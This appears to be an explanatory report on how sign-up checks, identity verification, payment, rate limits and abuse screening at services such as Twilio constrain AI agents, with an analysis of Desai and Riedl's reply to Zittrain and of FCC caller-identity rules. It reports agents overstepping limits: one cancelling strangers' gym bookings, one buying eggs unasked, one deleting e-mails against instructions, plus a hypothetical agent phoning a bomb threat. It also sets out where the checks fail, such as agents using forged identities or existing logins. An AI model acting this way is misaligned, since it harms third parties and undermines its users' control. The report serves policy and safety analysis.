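# How account checks, rate limits and abuse screening constrain AI agents that act through online services

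## What does an agent need before an online service will act for it?

An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans and takes actions through other programs, websites or services. The person or company it acts for is its principal. Agents rarely own telephone lines, publishing platforms or data centres, so they do most of their work in the outside world through other companies' services, and those companies set conditions. A company requires an account, may require proof of identity or a working payment card, usually limits the number of requests, and monitors for abuse. A check is any such control between a request and its effect. Companies built these checks mostly to stop spammers, fraudsters and resellers. As agents spread, lawyers and computer scientists have begun to ask how much the same checks would restrain software that pursues a harmful plan.

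Booking a restaurant table is a good small example because agents already do it and booking sites have fought automated customers for years. Fortune (2019) reported that Duplex, an automated caller Google first showed in 2018, looked for a free table through online booking partners and phoned the restaurant if that failed.

### How text becomes a telephone call

A language model only produces text. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states that its model "never runs anything on its own". A developer writes a program around the model and gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and the details it needs, such as the number to dial and the purpose of a phone call. When the user asks for a table for four on Friday, the model returns structured text that names the tool and fills in the details. The program reads this text, places the call and passes the outcome back to the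 model as more text. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools. Google Cloud's *Introduction to function calling* describes the same split between model and program.

To place the call, the program usually needs an API (application programming interface), a defined way for one program to ask another to do something. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, explain an API as a specification under which a program that sends information in a set structure can rely on getting a reply in a set structure, even if the reply is only an error code. Some requests fetch a value, such as the temperature in Atlanta, and change nothing. Others change something outside the program, such as by ringing a phone, charging a card or shipping a parcel. Computer scientists call this a side effect. One request often triggers several more, as when a shop's API calls a payment company's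 API before an order ships, and each company in the chain can refuse.

An agent can call the restaurant from the user's own phone and number. Google's Gemini assistant does this with its "Call for Me" feature of September 2026, introducing itself and letting the user follow a live transcript and take over, according to The Indian Express' *Google’s Gemini AI assistant can now call businesses for you*. To the phone company, this looks like an ordinary subscriber's call. An agent without access to a user's phone needs a company that places calls through an API, and the most common commercial ones, such as Twilio, require an authenticated account, as Desai and Riedl point out.

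### From sign-up to suspension

Suppose a small firm wants its agent to phone restaurants through such a calling service. The checks below appear roughly in the order the firm would meet them, though a service may skip some and postpone others.

When the firm signs up, it gives a name and accepts the service's terms, and the service creates a record where it can log the account's later activity. The name may be false. *Reservation scalpers are headed for Philly. Can restaurants clap back?* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that a Brown University student told the New Yorker in 2024 that he had made $70,000 by booking restaurant reservations under aliases and reselling them.

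The service then sends a code to an e-mail address or phone number. A correct reply shows that whoever is signing up can currently read messages sent there, but not who owns the address or number, or how many others the same person has. Some services also ask for a second proof at login. Resy, a restaurant booking site, was using two-factor authentication by 2023, according to The Star's *Restaurant owners are fed up with reservation-hoarding bots* (2023).

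Resy also had users tick a box to show that they were real people, and its competitor Tock added the same test that year. The tick-box is a simple CAPTCHA, a puzzle or behavioural test meant to admit people and stop software. It applies only at the moment it is passed, so a person can solve it and then let software run the account. Customers of a calling service with an API are meant to use software this way, by connecting their programs to the service. Such a service can use a CAPTCHA to protect its sign-up page, but can hardly use one to screen the calls.

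Identity verification goes further and ties the account to a real person or company through documents, a face image, a phone number or business records. Banks do this under "know your customer" rules. In Resy's *What Restaurant Operators Wish You Knew About Reservation Fraud*, a restaurateur named Chen describes a cruder version, checking IDs at the door against the name on the reservation. This check happens when the diner arrives, so it identifies the person who will use the reservation. A calling service that checked a passport when an account was opened in March can only presume that the same person is behind a call in October.

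Chen's restaurant also charges a booking fee of $2.50 per person, reasoning that bots typically have no valid card. A working card shows that its issuer will honour a charge up to some limit. Desai and Riedl describe a hypothetical agent that tries to buy a $24 million book for an absent-minded professor. The card company declines the charge, the shop's system returns a failure, and the agent reports that it could not buy the book. They add that payment ties users more closely to their identities. This is true when the card belongs to the person instructing the agent, but a card number alone does not establish that it does.

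Payment is also a recurring requirement, and it applies to companies that run agents too. On November 2, 2026, the agent Instinct could not answer WhatsApp users for part of the morning. According to NDTV Profit's *What Is Instinct?* (2026), Instinct's founder blamed a configuration fault at the company that had interrupted payments to a service provider.

Once the account is open, the service issues an API key, a secret string that must accompany each request. The key authenticates a request by showing which account it comes from. It does not identify the person or company behind the account, and anyone with a copy of the key can send requests under that account. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, divide identity binding into two steps, authenticating an identity and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. They note that some services can attribute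 an action only to a pseudonymous internet user and not to a specific person or company.

Requests with a valid key then count against a rate limit, which caps how many requests an account, key or network address may make in a given time. Resy reports that some restaurants similarly limit how many reservations an account can make in a week. These caps restrict only volume, so any limit loose enough for ordinary customers would still allow a single threatening phone call. Per-account limits are also less effective when one person holds many accounts.

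In abuse screening, a service examines content, behaviour and account signals to refuse, slow or suspend harmful use. Resy uses a machine-learning model to look for suspicious booking behaviour, and the company claims to have blocked more than 830 million instances of bot traffic in the first quarter of 2025. That figure is hard to interpret because it counts pieces of traffic, which could come from a few very busy programs, and a success rate can't be calculated without knowing how much got through.

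This kind of screening looks for behavior that resembles past abuse, and honest customers sometimes behave that way. In September 2026 a venture investor asked the agent Instinct to get him a table at a Manhattan steakhouse. According to ynet's *מתווכחים על ארוחה שאף אחד מהם לא טעם*, the agent sent Resy about 200 requests an hour and also checked availability every 0.4 seconds during the hours when new tables opened. The traffic probably looked to Resy like a reseller's, though the investor wanted only one table. Resy blocked the account, and the investor found out when he tried to book a dinner with his parents. Resy later restored his access but said that it does not allow outside bots.

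Suspension and tracing happen after an agent has acted. Closing an account prevents further calls but can't undo one that somebody has already answered. Tracing depends on how much accurate information the earlier checks collected, or on luck. The Inquirer reported that in January 2026 the owners of Mawn, a Cambodian restaurant in Philadelphia, cancelled all 11 bookings of a woman who had tried to sell dinner reservations there. The owners might never have identified her from the booking records alone, but she had advertised the reservations under her name in a Facebook group of 75,000 members, and people messaged them about the post.

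### The API and the browser

Services build APIs for software, but an agent can also use a website built for people by reading the page, clicking and typing in a browser. Anthropic publishes tool definitions for controlling a browser or a whole desktop. Instinct works this way, using a real browser on a cloud computer and the user's stored logins, according to *How to Detect Instinct’s AI Agent* (2026), a post by Fingerprint, which sells bot detection. Desai and Riedl observe that such an agent no longer needs a list of APIs in advance, because it can reach whatever a person can reach on the web. They considered these agents still fairly weak but expected them to improve quickly.

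The checks an agent faces depend on whether it uses a service's API or its website. With an API, the service can tell that software is calling and can refuse or charge for requests by key. On the website, the user's login takes the place of a key, and the service has to infer from behaviour whether a person or a program is using it. CAPTCHAs and IP reputation therefore matter more on the website. IP reputation is a score for a network address, based on its past use and on whether it belongs to a home or a data centre.

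Many companies now allow agents through one route but block them on another. According to Resy, diners can book a table inside ChatGPT, where they enter their details and confirm the reservation themselves. Resy blocks outside bots on its own site. Yelp admits agents only under a paid data licence, Delta does not let them book tickets, and JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab keep them out of customer accounts, according to UA.News' *Yelp, Delta and banks restrict AI agents*, which relays reporting by The Verge. The law is unsettled on how far companies can enforce such restrictions. Amazon sued the start-up Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon's site, and a court ordered Perplexity to stop. An appeals court overturned the order in August 2026, and Amazon has since filed an amended suit.

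In Britain, Meta's agent Muse uses special integrations with companies such as Marks & Spencer and easyJet and otherwise works through a company's website, according to Channel 24's *ИИ-боты начали срывать бронирования в ресторанах, и владельцы вновь обращаются к телефонам* (2026), which draws on the Guardian. Engadget's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (2026) reported that Muse also phones businesses for paying subscribers.

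A phone call bypasses the booking site's checks, so the restaurant has to rely on whoever answers to screen the caller. Dave Strauss, co-owner of the London restaurant Bouchon Racine, took a call from a nearly human voice, grew suspicious and asked whether it was a bot. It said it was, and he told it never to call again. That check worked because he thought to ask and the software answered truthfully. Engadget reports that in a Muse call to a car dealership, which a Meta employee made public, the agent said it was calling on his behalf and transcribing, but did not expressly identify itself as an AI.

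### Three starting positions

How much the checks matter depends on what the agent starts with and whose orders it follows. It may have access to its user's accounts and run errands for that user, it may serve a malicious user, or it may act without anyone's permission.

| Check | Agent holding its user's own accounts | Agent directed by a malicious user | Agent acting without anyone's permission |
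|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up, confirmation, CAPTCHA | The user passed them earlier | The user can pass them in person | The agent faces them alone, unless it already has a login |
| Identity verification, payment | Rest on the user's real details | Expose the user, unless the details are false or someone else's | The agent has no documents or card of its own |
| API key or login | The user supplies it | The user supplies it | The agent has only what it already holds or can obtain |
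| Rate limit, abuse screening | Apply, and may stop honest errands | Apply, most of all to large campaigns | Apply |
| Suspension, tracing | Reach the user | Reach the user if the account details are true | Can close the account, but may lead to someone who gave no order |

The Gemini caller and the investor's Instinct both act through their users' accounts. The users passed the admission checks beforehand, perhaps years ago, so only the checks on conduct remain, and the human customer bears any penalty for the agent's clumsiness.

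An agent working for a malicious user can often get past the early checks, because they test a person, and the user can solve the puzzle, show a document and then give the agent a working login. The checks still increase the user's risk of being identified and limit the scale of what the agent can do. Desai and Riedl imagine someone ordering 200,000 false political posts over two weeks, made to look like the work of many different people. That is about 14,300 posts a day, far too many for one plausible account, so the user would need many accounts, each of which would have to survive screening.

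An agent can act without permission in two quite different situations. It may have left its operator's control with no credentials, in which case it has to pass every check by itself. Desai and Riedl's argument that authentication restrains rogue agents looks most plausible in this case. Or it may depart from its instructions while still logged in as its user. It has then already passed every admission check, and its first unauthorised request looks to the service like one from a customer in good standing. The prospect of being traced may deter a person, but it may deter an agent very little because, as Desai and Riedl note, software does not register penalties in the way a rational human does. Tracing an unauthorised agent can still help someone to shut it down.

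## Why might these checks stop a rogue agent?

In July 2024 Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, published an essay in The Atlantic called "We Need to Control AI Agents Now". In one example, as retold by Desai and Riedl, someone asks an agent for help coping with a boring class, and the agent phones in a bomb threat. The request is harmless, and the threat presumably fulfils it by ending the class. Zittrain also imagined agents that persuade large numbers of people to make such threats, and agents that join a game's fan forums to slip in political messages.

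In *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), an October episode of the Lawfare podcast, Zittrain explained why he wanted new controls before agents became common. An agent receives a general goal and works out the steps itself, so it may choose steps its user would never have approved. It can act outside the chat window, for example by ordering pizzas or trading shares, and it can keep running long after the person who started it has lost interest. The controls he wanted included labels on agents' traffic and a cap on the number of steps an agent may take before a person has to renew it.

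Milder versions of the boring-class story have since happened. According to Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies*, in 2026 an agent got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations.

### A reply in five premises

Deven Desai, who teaches business law at Georgia Tech, and Mark Riedl, a computer scientist there, think Zittrain overlooks the services an agent would have to use. They first posted their reply in 2025, and the Berkeley Technology Law Journal published it in 2026. Desai and Riedl do not number their steps, but the argument rests on five premises:

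1. An agent can act in the outside world only through services that other companies run.
2. Those services require accounts.
3. Accounts and payments lead back to people.
4. The companies have good reason to refuse abuse, and the means to do it.
5. Rate limits cap how much an account can do.

They conclude that agents will face the same barriers that already hold back spammers and bot farms, and that companies will keep or raise these barriers as agents spread. They do not claim that the barriers will hold. They write that a malicious user is unlikely to gain anonymity from an agent "without going through additional steps", such as setting up service and card accounts that hide the user's identity. They add that anyone with some programming ability could already carry out most of the feared scenarios without an agent. This is a fair point about malicious users, but it does not apply to the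 person in the boring class, who would never have written a program to phone in a threat.

Agents clearly depend on other companies' services. An agent told to buy two pints of blueberries for no more than $4 each can't do it unless the shop cooperates. But that cooperation can be minimal. Desai and Riedl cite a 2024 case that cost the food-delivery company Grubhub $25 million and included an allegation that it had added restaurants without their permission. Late orders and customer complaints followed, which Desai and Riedl take as a sign that intermediaries have to work with sellers. The case also suggests that orders reached restaurants that had never agreed to take them.

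### The model's training comes first

The model behind an agent has to come up with a harmful plan before the agent meets any company's checks, so Desai and Riedl count the model's training as the first barrier. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. People then score the model's answers, a separate program learns to predict those scores, and the developers use its predictions to make highly rated answers more likely. The stated aim is a helpful, honest and harmless model. Most well-known models would probably refuse a direct request to plan a bomb threat. A determined user would have to find a model without this training or "jailbreak" one, which means wording a prompt so that it overrides the training.

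But a model that refuses to plan a bomb threat might still make one to achieve a harmless goal. Desai and Riedl consider this unlikely too with most available models, unless the user makes an effort to bring it about. The gym booking is some evidence that training controls an agent's choice of means less reliably than they expect, but it is only one case, and cancelling a stranger's reservation is far less serious than a bomb threat.

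### How the examples fare

The $24 million book is Desai and Riedl's best case for payment as a check. It is based on a real incident around 2010, when the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two Amazon sellers asking absurd sums for the same used book. As Zittrain told the story on the podcast, one seller's software apparently set its price at 99% of the other's, while the other's added about 30% to the first. Each round multiplied the price by 0.99 × 1.30, or about 1.29. Zittrain recalled a peak of about $2.4 million, while Desai and Riedl use the $24 million from a 2011 Wired headline. At one round a day, the price would take about nine days to rise from the lower figure to the higher.

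In Desai and Riedl's version, a credit limit stops the purchase, but such a limit can still allow large overpayments. A book that starts at $20 and rises 29% a day costs about $4,000 after three weeks, so an agent using a card with a $5,000 limit could buy it for 200 times its starting price. For errors of this size, Desai and Riedl rely on other protections. A bank can alert the customer to any purchase above, say, $250, and she can dispute the charge afterwards. If an agent company's mistakes cause too many disputes, shops can stop accepting its agents.

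In February 2025, a Washington Post columnist reported that OpenAI's Operator agent had bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and delivery, without consulting him. No check stopped the purchase, but his card company notified him, and he could have tried to cancel it.

These protections do little against a bomb threat. It takes one cheap call, so neither a credit limit nor a rate limit would stop it, and nobody can reverse an evacuation the way a bank reverses a charge. Desai and Riedl instead argue that the agent would have to know of a service that places calls, have access to it and authenticate with an account, as Twilio requires. They acknowledge that an agent could plausibly know of such a service, for instance because its maker wants it to phone restaurants and hotels that don't take online reservations. An agent with a working account for those calls could also use it to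 make the threat. The calling service would then have to recognise the threat in time, or somebody would have to trace the call afterwards.

Tracing the call would lead to the bored user or to the agent's maker. The user never meant to threaten anyone, so the risk of being caught could not have deterred them. The maker would have a strong reason to fix the agent, which would help with later calls, but only after this one had been made.

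The premise that companies have reason to refuse abuse is also weaker here than in shopping. Desai and Riedl argue that a service which tolerates abuse risks being banned by other companies. When an agent buys the wrong book, the bank, the shop and the agent company all stand to lose money or customers. When an agent makes a hoax call, the school and the police bear most of the harm. Zittrain made a more general version of this point on the podcast, saying that where agents act at the borders between organisations, "nobody is asked to internalize the risk". A calling service may still care about its reputation and legal exposure, but we would have to check how much it spends on screening, because we can't infer that from incentives alone.

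The reply applies better to the example of the 200,000 false posts, in which someone hostile to the American government orders 100,000 posts claiming that Donald Trump is a paid puppet of Russia and another 100,000 claiming that Nancy Pelosi is a paid operative for China. Rate limits force the user to spread these posts over many accounts, and Desai and Riedl observe that people who run bot farms already have to work hard to create untraceable accounts or hijack real ones.

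Rate limits thus restrain such a campaign only to the extent that extra accounts are hard to get. They would do almost nothing about the agent in the fan forum, because it can chat about a game for weeks and sometimes bring up politics without exceeding any limit loose enough for a talkative person.

### What Desai and Riedl concede

Desai and Riedl accept that screen-operating agents weaken part of their case, because a browser lets an agent find services that its developer never connected. They single out OpenClaw, which Krebs on Security (2026) describes as an open-source agent, released in November 2025, that runs on the user's own computer. OpenClaw can execute any command its owner could type, and Desai and Riedl acknowledge that this gets around any barrier that depends on the agent not knowing about other APIs. They answer that even a skilled agent must still get past requirements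 such as authentication. This argument is weaker for an agent like OpenClaw, which often works through accounts its owner has already connected.

Desai and Riedl also cite *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study of OpenClaw agents, and stress that malicious users initiated all the malicious behaviour in it. Participants often got an agent to begin a harmful action, though many needed considerable effort and some failed. A study in which people try to misuse an agent can show how hard misuse is, but it is much weaker evidence of how often an agent goes wrong for a well-meaning owner. They mention one such owner, a security researcher at Meta whose OpenClaw agent deleted messages, ignoring her instructions about archiving e-mail.

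Fake and hijacked accounts are the most important concession because they affect whether accounts can be traced to people. Desai and Riedl treat the effort of obtaining such accounts as a deterrent but give no figures for it. In a footnote, they say that services typically issue API keys to users who have verified their identity, "such as with an email verification or credit card". A confirmed e-mail address does not identify its owner, so investigators may be unable to trace many accounts that count as verified in this sense.

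Payment can also leave only a weak trail. Zittrain agreed on the podcast that a subscription can be traced back to the user, and that having to renew it gives the user a chance to notice a problem. But he said someone could buy ten years of computing in advance and then leave the agent unattended. His example was a "curse" in which a person pays $500 for an agent to make somebody miserable online wherever their name appears, while posing as hundreds of people. By the time anyone investigates, the person who paid may have forgotten the grudge. A payment record might still identify them, but he thought even finding where such an agent was running could be very hard.

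Desai and Riedl focus mostly on malicious users, such as people who jailbreak a model, hide their identity or run disinformation campaigns, and ask what would hinder them. They say little about an agent that pursues a harmful plan without being told to, even though they set out to address "rogue" agents too. Such an agent might get past the early checks by pretending to be a person, even without documents or a card of its own.

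### Agents that pass for people

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, start from much the same premise as Desai and Riedl. Agents need outside services, so the providers of those services can set conditions for access. A bank, for example, could turn away agents that lack an identifier from a trusted company.

They then object that an agent can bypass an API by using a service the way a person would. If the service requires proof that its customer is human, the agent might generate a false identity document or steal a real one. If this works, the account on file will lead to an invented person or to a victim who knows nothing about it. The service may also apply its rules for human customers and never check for signs of an agent.

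Chan and colleagues suggest that services could build tests that detect disguised software, as CAPTCHAs try to do, or demand proof of human identity for high-risk actions. They warn that any such measure has to keep working as agents improve, and they leave open how to balance it against privacy.

They also suggest that agents may imitate human users less than one might fear, because APIs are usually more convenient and efficient than websites built for people, so many users and developers will probably keep using them. This seems right for honest users, who have no reason to hide. It is much less reassuring about an agent that an API has already refused, or a user who expects a refusal, because the website may be their only remaining option.

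The same paper shows why training, the barrier that Desai and Riedl put first, may be missing in the cases that matter most. Most capable models run on the computers of a company that can watch what they do. But people can download some models and run them on their own or rented machines, and Chan and colleagues note that a malicious user might do so to avoid detection. A company that rents out computers could notice a large deployment because it uses a lot of computing power. A single agent on one machine would be much harder to spot, and the checks at outside services might be the only ones it meets.

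### What evidence would test the argument

The premise that agents need other companies' services follows largely from how the internet works. The other premises are empirical, and whether each is true can vary by service. The premise about tracing combines two claims that need different evidence. One is that an account identifies somebody, and the other is that the prospect of being identified changes what people or agents do.

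| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Services require accounts | Sign-up rules that cover every route to the service; agents that fail to complete sign-up alone | Routes that need no account; agents that open accounts without help |
| Accounts and payments lead back to people | Investigators regularly identify the owners of abusive accounts | Sellers offer verified or stolen accounts cheaply; agents pass identity checks with false details |
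| Companies refuse abuse | Services stop most known harmful requests and few honest ones | Harmful requests succeed in tests or in real incidents |
| Rate limits cap volume | Low limits, together with a high cost for each extra account | Cheap extra accounts; serious harms that need only a few requests |

Some evidence about how well these checks work is hard to get. Companies know how many requests they refuse, but they often can't know how many harmful ones they missed. Public incidents overrepresent the checks that failed, because an agent that gives up at a sign-up page rarely makes the news. Controlled tests avoid this problem because the researchers know what every agent attempted, but their results go out of date as agents improve. A successful sign-up in 2024 shows that an agent could already pass the check then, but a failed one is only weak evidence that an agent released in 2026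 would fail too.

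## How do telephone services decide who may call or text?

Twilio, which Desai and Riedl mention in their reply to the bomb-threat example, places calls and sends texts for its customers' programs. Its published rules are detailed enough to show what such a login involves. The rules for an account depend largely on whether it is a trial, individual or business account.

### The trial account

The small firm that wants its agent to phone restaurants can open a trial account with Twilio. It must confirm an e-mail address and a personal phone number and describe its project, but it doesn't need a credit card. The trial lasts 30 days and includes 75 minutes of calls, 100 texts and 3,000 e-mails.

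An AI agent using a Twilio trial account can't yet phone a restaurant, because it can reach only numbers that the firm running it has verified by entering a code Twilio sends to each one. Twilio allows five such numbers per account, all in the country where the firm signed up. Texts must follow Twilio's templates, such as an appointment reminder. The firm can write its own instructions for calls, although Twilio blocks some commands. Twilio also tries to stop people from collecting trials by limiting each organisation to two trial accounts and each recipient's number to three accounts worldwide.

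The code requirement for trial accounts is a strong check, and it works without Twilio knowing the customer's real name or judging what is said. A school is unlikely to pass on a code to a firm it has never heard of, so an agent on a trial account would have great trouble threatening it by phone. But the same rule makes the trial useless for almost all real errands, so customers have to upgrade to do them.

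Twilio ties its trial restrictions to the account's status, so an upgraded account keeps the credentials it had on trial. A program that already holds those credentials can therefore call strangers once its owner has upgraded and Twilio has approved the owner's details.

### What Twilio wants to know before a real call

To upgrade, the firm creates a profile, adds an address, loads a starting balance and enters payment details. This removes the limits on recipients and wording. Twilio's *Requirements for Calling US and Canada Numbers (+1 Country Code)* states that since July 2024 a customer has also needed an approved profile to call any number in the United States or Canada, and that a review can take seven business days. Twilio's support staff cannot lift this restriction.

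Twilio customers can have an individual or a business profile. For an individual profile, according to Twilio's *Create a Primary Customer Profile*, the customer gives a name, date of birth and address, uploads a photo ID and takes a photo of themselves. A business profile includes company details and a person's job title and name as it appears on their government ID. Twilio's *Primary compliance profiles* cautions that approval means only that the data met Twilio's requirements, not that the customer complies with the law.

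Persona, an outside company, checks the documents. As Twilio describes the process, Persona compares the details on the ID with official databases and with what the customer has entered. It then compares a selfie with the photo on the ID and looks for signs that a live person took it. After three failed attempts, the customer can ask Twilio's staff to review the case. A customer without an acceptable document can complete the upgrade with the help of a colleague or partner who has one, so the person on file is sometimes not the one who will run the account.

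Since October 2025, Twilio has required new accounts from outside the United States and Canada to have a business profile, not just an individual one, to call numbers in those countries. It exempted existing individual profiles, and it made a similar exception when it tightened its limits on simultaneous calls in February 2026. An old account can therefore do more than a new one that has passed the same checks, which presumably makes old accounts more attractive to anyone who wants to misuse someone else's account.

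An agent without its own account would need a document and a face to pass these checks, and it might have to wait a week. An agent using its user's approved account skips them, and Twilio learned little from reviewing the user about what any later call would contain.

### How fast and how far

Once approved, a customer faces limits on call volume. By default, Twilio starts one call per second for each account. If a program requests more, the extra calls wait in a queue, and Twilio cancels any that wait more than 24 hours. A newly upgraded individual account can have only three calls in progress at once, while a business account has no such cap and can also raise its limit on calls per second.

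A limit of one call per second still allows 86,400 calls a day. For individuals, the cap on simultaneous calls matters more. If each call lasts 30 seconds, three lines can handle six calls a minute, or 8,640 a day. That is far too few to reach every voter in a large state, but enough to harass a town.

Telnyx, a competitor of Twilio, gives a new customer $5 in credit and one verified number at a time, which the customer can change ten times in all, according to its *Trial Account Privileges & Limitations*. For customers who connect their own phone systems over the internet, an arrangement called SIP trunking, Telnyx's *Calls Per Second (CPS) Limits* sets a default of 20 calls per second from one network address, which would be about 1.7 million calls a day. Twilio's default for the same kind of connection is one call per second on each line in each region. Telnyx also counts calls by username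 where a customer logs in with one, so spreading traffic over several addresses does not raise the limit.

Neither company describes its limit as a judgement about harm. Telnyx writes that it does not mean to restrict legitimate high-volume customers and may grant them custom limits. The twentyfold gap between two large providers' limits also suggests that the limits have more to do with managing traffic than with estimating how many calls would be dangerous.

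Customers who want to place calls faster sometimes have to meet conditions on their calling patterns. Twilio's *Calls per Second (CPS)* requires trunking customers who buy a higher calls-per-second rate to keep their average call length above 30 seconds. Unwanted recorded calls tend to fail this condition because people hang up. The test thus uses recipients' behaviour to infer whether they wanted the calls, but it needs many calls to produce a meaningful average.

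Twilio says it also limits which numbers customers can call to protect them from fraud and unexpectedly large bills. It divides each country's numbers into low-risk and higher-risk groups by their risk of fraud. Twilio's *International Voice Dialing Geographic Permissions and How They Work* explains that every account can call the low-risk numbers once its holder has switched the country on, but only upgraded accounts can call the others. An ordinary school line is probably in the low-risk group.

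The account holder can change these country settings for calls on Twilio's website or through its API, so an agent with full control of the account could presumably enable calls for a country by itself. Twilio does not let account holders change the settings for text messages through the API, citing security. It also keeps a separate list of blocked numbers that only its support team can unblock.

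Twilio makes customers responsible for reporting irregular activity. After a report, it can suspend the whole account or block a range of numbers while it investigates. Relying on customers to report makes sense when a thief has taken over the account, but much less sense when the customer is behind the calls.

### Texts need a second registration

Texts to American phones are subject to a check that calls aren't. American carriers treat every message from a Twilio number as coming from an application, even when a hobbyist sends it. Anyone texting from an ordinary ten-digit Twilio number has to register under a scheme called A2P 10DLC ("application-to-person" messaging over a "10-digit long code"). According to Twilio's *Programmable Messaging and A2P 10DLC*, the scheme is meant to ensure that somebody has verified the sender and that the recipients have agreed to the messages.

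The registration has two main parts. A "brand" describes who is sending and a "campaign" describes what they will send. Suppose the firm's owner works alone and has no business tax number. In the procedure that Twilio sets out for such sole proprietors, she first needs an approved profile, and then registers as follows:

1. She assigns her phone number to a messaging service, the group of numbers that the campaign will use.
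2. She registers a brand with her name, e-mail address, postal address and mobile number. She has 24 hours to answer a code sent to the mobile phone, which has to be a real American or Canadian one and can't be a number rented from a company like Twilio.
3. She registers a campaign. She describes its purpose, supplies at least two sample messages, explains how people will agree to receive them and links to proof of this, a privacy policy and terms of service.
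4. Reviewers examine the campaign by hand, which takes up to five business days, and software checks the web pages she has linked to.

Twilio usually approves the brand within minutes of the verification code. Campaign approval is harder to get, and applicants most often fail because the way they obtain consent breaks the rules. The number cannot send texts until the campaign is approved.

The Campaign Registry, a central body, tracks how many brands are registered with the same contact details across all providers. One mobile number can support up to three sole-proprietor brands, and one e-mail or postal address can support up to ten brands. Unlike most limits, the phone limit prevents a customer who has used up her allowance at Twilio from starting again at a competitor with the same phone, though someone with many phones could still get around it.

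A sole proprietor can send about 3,000 texts a day across the American carriers, including up to 1,000 to T-Mobile customers. At that rate, texting 100,000 people once would take about 33 days, or about 11 with three brands registered to the same mobile number. Small companies with a tax number can send about 6,000 a day, and larger ones can send far more if the registry gives them a high enough trust score.

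A language model could write most of the paperwork. Twilio offers an assistant, still in testing, that uses OpenAI's technology to fill out the campaign form from a short description. A well-written application therefore shows very little about the applicant. The applicant also needs a mobile phone, the identity documents behind the profile, money for the fees and a working website that matches the brand, none of which a language model can supply just by writing.

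The reviewers also see sample messages rather than the ones actually sent. Registration would not stop an agent with an approved campaign for restaurant offers from texting threats. Twilio tells customers that carriers filter registered traffic less, so approval may slightly weaken that later check. Carriers can still block individual messages, and recipients can complain.

The scheme also does not cover every text. Toll-free numbers have their own verification process, and companies that only send login codes can use a separate Twilio product without registering.

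### What American law requires

Twilio's identity checks go well beyond what the law spells out. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, requires a provider that puts its customers' calls onto the network to take "affirmative, effective measures" against illegal calls, including knowing its customers and exercising due diligence. According to the FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), the agency has never prescribed particular steps. It has recommended caution with customers who want to make a large number of calls, but has let each provider decide what counts as large.

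On April 30, 2026, the FCC proposed stricter rules for how phone providers identify their customers. Providers would have to obtain at least a name, a physical address, a government-issued identification number and a second phone number from every new or renewing customer before that customer can make calls. High-volume customers would also have to state what they want the service for and the network address they will call from. Providers would have to verify the information, keep it for four years after the customer leaves and check it again when something looks suspicious, according to DLA Piper's *FCC seeks more prescriptive “know your customer” obligations for originating providers* (2026).

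American banks already collect each customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and keep them for five years after the account closes. The FCC uses this as a model for telephone services because it expects identity checks to deter some scammers and help investigators find the others. It cites an estimate that phone scams defraud Americans of $850 million a year.

Several of the questions the FCC asks bear directly on agents, even though it wrote them with human scammers in mind:

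- It asks whether to demand more from customers who use dialling platforms that hardly check their own users. A company whose agent makes calls for thousands of subscribers would raise the same problem. The phone provider might know the company very well and the subscribers not at all.
- It asks whether the rules should differ for prepaid service, including prepaid SIM cards, which people can buy in bulk to stock a SIM farm.
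- It asks how to treat network addresses, since callers can change or disguise them.

An industry group wanted the FCC to let providers rely on identity checks that another company had already done. The FCC declined for now because it feared a loophole. But it did ask whether to shield providers from liability if they use effective AI or other automated systems to check customers and prevent illegal calls, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes to Clarify and Expand Know-Your-Customer Obligations for Voice Providers* (2026).

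In May 2026 the FCC proposed stricter duties for providers that accept calls from other providers. According to National Law Review, they would have to vet those partners, monitor traffic and validate caller-ID information. The proposal would also extend existing obligations from high-volume robocalls to all illegal calls. Those obligations would then cover even a single illegal call by an agent, although monitoring that looks for patterns would have little to detect in one call.

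In November 2026 the FCC adopted rules that require internet phone companies to obtain new certifications before they can get American numbers directly, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. It also voted to ban several Chinese telecom firms from getting numbers directly (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*). These rules apply to phone companies and affect their customers only indirectly.

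In October 2026 the FCC was considering a conservative group's request to relax its rules on political robocalls before the midterm elections, and the request covered AI-generated voices, according to Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

### The cloned Biden voice and the company that vouched for it

Callers can "spoof" a number, making a false one appear on the recipient's screen. Under STIR/SHAKEN, the American system for authenticating caller ID, a provider adds an attestation to a call, and other companies along the route can take it into account. In January 2024, the provider Lingo Telecom vouched through this system for robocalls in New Hampshire that used a clone of Joe Biden's voice.

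An attestation is only as reliable as the provider's knowledge of its customer. The FCC found that Lingo had not used reasonable know-your-customer procedures and had therefore applied incorrect attestations to spoofed robocalls, in apparent violation of FCC rules. A false attestation may be worse than none if it makes a spoofed call look more trustworthy.

Later in 2024 Lingo settled with the FCC and agreed to collect much more from its business customers. It now has to obtain the following, with supporting records for most of it:

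- the company's legal name and where it was formed;
- recent proof that the company is in good standing there;
- a federal or business registration number, if it has one;
- a physical address and a working phone number;
- what the company sells, with evidence such as a website or shopfront;
- the name of a person authorised to act for it.

These terms may prevent few misleading political calls. The settlement lists political consulting as an example of a customer's business. A real consultancy with valid papers could meet every requirement and then send a recording with a cloned voice, because none of the requirements concern the content of calls. The terms would work better against a shell company with no offices or website. They would also discourage customers who fear being found, and give investigators a name and an address.

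Even an accurate attestation can only help to show whether a caller is misusing somebody else's number. It doesn't show whether the voice is genuine or the message is true, and a person who makes a threat from their own number isn't spoofing.

### Tracing a call afterwards

When prevention fails, investigators have to trace the call back to the caller. A call can pass from the caller's phone company through one or more intermediate companies to the recipient's. American providers must answer a trace request from the FCC, the police or the industry's own tracing group within 24 hours (Keith, 2026, *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*). If investigators had to ask three companies in turn and each took the full 24 hours, the trace would take three days.

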